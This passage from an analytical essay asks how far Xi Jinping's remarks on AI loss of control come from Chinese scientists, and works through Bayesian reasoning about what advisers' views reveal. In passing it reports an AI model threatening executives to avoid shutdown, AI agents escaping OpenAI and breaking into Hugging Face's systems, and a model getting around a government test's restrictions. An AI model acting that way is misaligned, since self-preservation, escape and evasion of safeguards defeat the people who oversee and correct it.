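| April 2025 | | Xi calls AI's risks "unprecedented" |
| September 2025 | | An expanded framework adds a sudden leap in intelligence |
| July 2026 | | Xi speaks of loss of control |

Scientists clearly had the strong form of the idea first. Xi used the word "controllable" before any of the Chinese statements in the table, but at the 2025 session he also wanted "controllable" chips and software, meaning ones that foreigners could not cut off.

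The two speeches of July 2023 show that a short interval between a scientist's remarks and an official's can be misleading evidence of influence. Ambassador Zhang Jun, whom MIRI quotes at length, also compared AI to a runaway wild horse. Zeng addressed the same meeting, but his speech probably didn't prompt the comparison, because ambassadors normally bring a prepared text to the Security Council. If Zeng or his colleagues influenced that text, they did so earlier.

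The content of the 2024 framework is the strongest evidence that scientists' ideas reached the government. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), the regulators wrote that they could not rule out a future AI that acquires resources, replicates itself, becomes self-aware and seeks power. Officials are unlikely to have come up with this list themselves. It follows from the argument, which Western researchers developed in the 2000s, that a machine can usually pursue any goal better if it has more resources and nobody can switch it off. The scientists who met in Beijing had proposed banning self-replication and power-seeking six months before the framework.

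None of these details appears in Xi's speech. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, writing for DigiChina, sees another borrowing in Xi's 2025 remarks. Xi called AI a potential "global public good", a term scientists had used at a 2024 meeting in Venice. But the scientists were referring to AI safety, not AI itself. Xi had also called COVID vaccines a global public good in 2020, so he probably did not need to learn the phrase from scientists.

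Xi has had many opportunities to hear more than one side. Gao Wen lectured the Politburo in 2018 and Zheng Nanning did so in 2025, but neither is known for warning about loss of control. Toner describes Zheng as an old-school researcher in computer vision. Xi wrote to Yao in June 2024, but the published letter is about training talented students. If Xi began to sound more worried in public although his official lecturers were not especially worried, he may have learned from someone else or from events.

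It is too early to say whether the concern will last. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan 2025) finds that since 2017 policy has swung between control and growth, depending on how the leaders see China's technology and economy. On this account, Xi felt able to talk about risk in 2025 because DeepSeek had made China look strong, and he might stop if China's technology or economy falters. So far the language has become stronger with each statement, which is mild evidence that he means it.

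A sacrifice for the sake of AI safety would be better evidence of what the leaders believe. In May 2026 the internet regulator and other agencies issued guidelines asking developers of AI agents to improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour, and stating that users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. Complying will cost companies a little. But "operational loss of control" in these guidelines seems to mean an agent malfunctioning at work, not AI causing human extinction. Rao reports that in September Beijing dismissed American calls to slow AI development. This suggests the leaders did not think catastrophe was close, but they also had an obvious reason to distrust such advice from the country that was ahead.

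China's regulators therefore very probably got the idea of losing control of AI from scientists. Xi has also adopted the scientists' words, but it is unclear how much of their meaning he shares.

### What has changed since Qian Xuesen's time

In 1956 hardly anyone in China could check what Qian said about missiles. Xi can choose among thousands of AI researchers, and they disagree. This makes it harder for any one of them to persuade him of something new, and easier for him, or whoever arranges his briefings, to find an expert who already agrees with him.

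The existence of the missile academy in 1957 showed that the leaders wanted missiles, because the programme could not have existed otherwise. But private companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba can now work toward AGI whether or not Xi believes in it. High Capacity calls it puzzling that Chinese technology executives talk so often about AGI when the government hardly does. This is less puzzling if the executives and the government are addressing different audiences. Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, said in September 2025 that AGI was a certainty and superintelligence the ultimate goal. Jamestown treats such remarks as a sign of the Party's thinking, but Wu had investors and engineers to attract. The executives do have access to Xi, who met DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, in 2025.

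Much of the evidence comes from abroad. When Yao warned about deception, he described a model that sent threatening emails to company executives to avoid being shut down, an example that closely matches a test the American company Anthropic had published the month before. In July 2026, AI agents escaped from OpenAI and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face then used a Chinese model to analyse the attack. Xi's advisers can read about such cases as easily as Yao can, so a leader and a scientist may agree because they saw the same news, without either having persuaded or picked the other.

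Leaders today can also try chatbots themselves, whereas Mao had to take the harvest reports of 1958 on trust. This should protect them from the worst exaggerations, though a good answer today does not show what models will do in five years. Leaders can also see some failures. In August 2026, according to The Straits Times, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around the restrictions of a British government test. Mao gave up bad technical ideas once he saw the damage, and Xi may do the same after smaller accidents, but nobody would survive the accident that Zeng fears.

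Power is also more concentrated under Xi than it was in 1980, when Song Jian's charts were useful partly because several leaders had to agree. Xi has filled the Standing Committee with his allies, so he has less need of science to win arguments there. A scientist now has fewer people to persuade and could have a large effect if he succeeded. But he and any sponsor who passes on his advice also have more to lose by telling Xi something unwelcome.

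This affects what scientists say in public. Lawfare points out that Chinese experts may give advice on AI within political limits but cannot put independent pressure on the government, as American companies and campaigners do. After the Shanghai speech, Fudan University published praise from Xue Lan, who heads the government's expert committee on AI governance. Xue said that Xi's four questions, including the one about thinking machines, were exactly the ones researchers around the world needed to work on. He may well believe this, since he has worried about AI for years, but he would have been very unlikely to say on state television that Xi had asked the wrong questions.

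### From an adviser's belief to a leader's

One of Xi's advisers expects AGI. How strongly this suggests that Xi expects it too depends on how much more likely a leader who expects AGI is to have such an adviser than a leader who does not. The figures below are invented to illustrate the reasoning.

Suppose the analyst starts with a 30 per cent chance that the leader expects AGI. Out of 100 such leaders, 30 would expect it and 70 would not. Suppose also that 60 per cent of the believers' advisers expect AGI, and 40 per cent of the doubters' advisers. Then 18 believers (60 per cent of 30) and 28 doubters (40 per cent of 70) have an adviser who expects AGI. If the analyst learns that the leader's adviser expects AGI, the leader must be one of these 46, of whom 18 are believers, so the chance rises from 30 to 39 per cent.

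Multiplying the odds, 30 to 70, by the ratio of the two percentages, 1.5, gives the same result. The table gives the answer for other ratios.

| Adviser expects AGI, if the leader does | Adviser expects AGI, if the leader does not | Ratio | Chance that the leader expects AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 1 | 30% |
| 60% | 40% | 1.5 | 39% |
| 80% | 20% | 4 | 63% |

Selection raises the ratio. If leaders who expect AGI mostly appoint people who agree with them, and doubters do the same, the percentages move apart, perhaps as far as 80 and 20.

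Transmission also raises the ratio, even if leaders pick their advisers at random. If 20 leaders believe in AGI and 80 doubt it, and half of each group has an adviser who expects it, then 10 believers and 40 doubters have such an adviser. If these advisers persuade a quarter of the 40 doubters, there will be 30 believers, 20 of whom have such an adviser, and 70 doubters, 30 of whom do. That is 67 per cent of believers and 43 per cent of doubters, a ratio of about 1.6. An analyst who learns that a leader's adviser expects AGI should therefore raise the probability that the leader believes in it from 30 per cent to 40.

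The analyst can therefore learn something about the leader's belief without knowing whether the adviser caused it. Historians still arguing about Song Jian need to know whether leaders were persuaded by him or chose him because they already agreed, but someone who only wants to know what Xi thinks now does not. The distinction does matter for judging whether a new scientific argument could change Xi's mind.

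Public conformity has the opposite effect, because the analyst hears only what advisers say. In the strong case, the ratio is 4. If half of all advisers would publicly say they expect AGI whatever they really thought, because it is fashionable or helps them raise money, then 90 per cent would say so under a believing leader (the 50 per cent who always would, plus 80 per cent of the rest) and 60 per cent under a doubting one. The ratio would fall from 4 to 1.5, and the probability that the leader believes in AGI would fall from 63 per cent to 39.

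When advisers conform by repeating Xi's real opinion, their statements are evidence of it. But an analyst who has already read Xi's speech learns almost nothing more from Xue Lan's praise of it, and treating that praise as separate evidence would count the speech twice. The same is true when an adviser reacts to American research that the analyst has also read.

The inference is even weaker when a leader has many advisers. With a ratio of 1.5, an adviser who expects AGI raises the chance that the leader does too from 30 to 39 per cent, and a second, independent adviser who doubts it brings the chance back to 30. Quoting Yao without Gao Wen therefore biases the estimate. If each of ten independent advisers to a doubting leader has a 40 per cent chance of expecting AGI, the chance that at least one does is over 99 per cent, so an analyst who looks for such an adviser will almost certainly find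 one and learn almost nothing about the leader.

For a typical public statement by a Chinese AI scientist today, a likelihood ratio of 1.5 seems generous. The ratio would have been much higher for Qian in 1956, when the leaders had one rocket expert and had put him in charge of a missile academy. An appointment like that is harder to fake than a speech. If Xi gave Zhu control of the country's best chips, or invited Yao to lecture the Politburo on existential risk, that would be stronger evidence than interviews. The last lecturer he chose was Zheng Nanning. If a leader who does not expect AGI is 1.5 times more likely to choose someone like Zheng, the analyst should lower the probability that Xi expects AGI from 30 per cent to 22.
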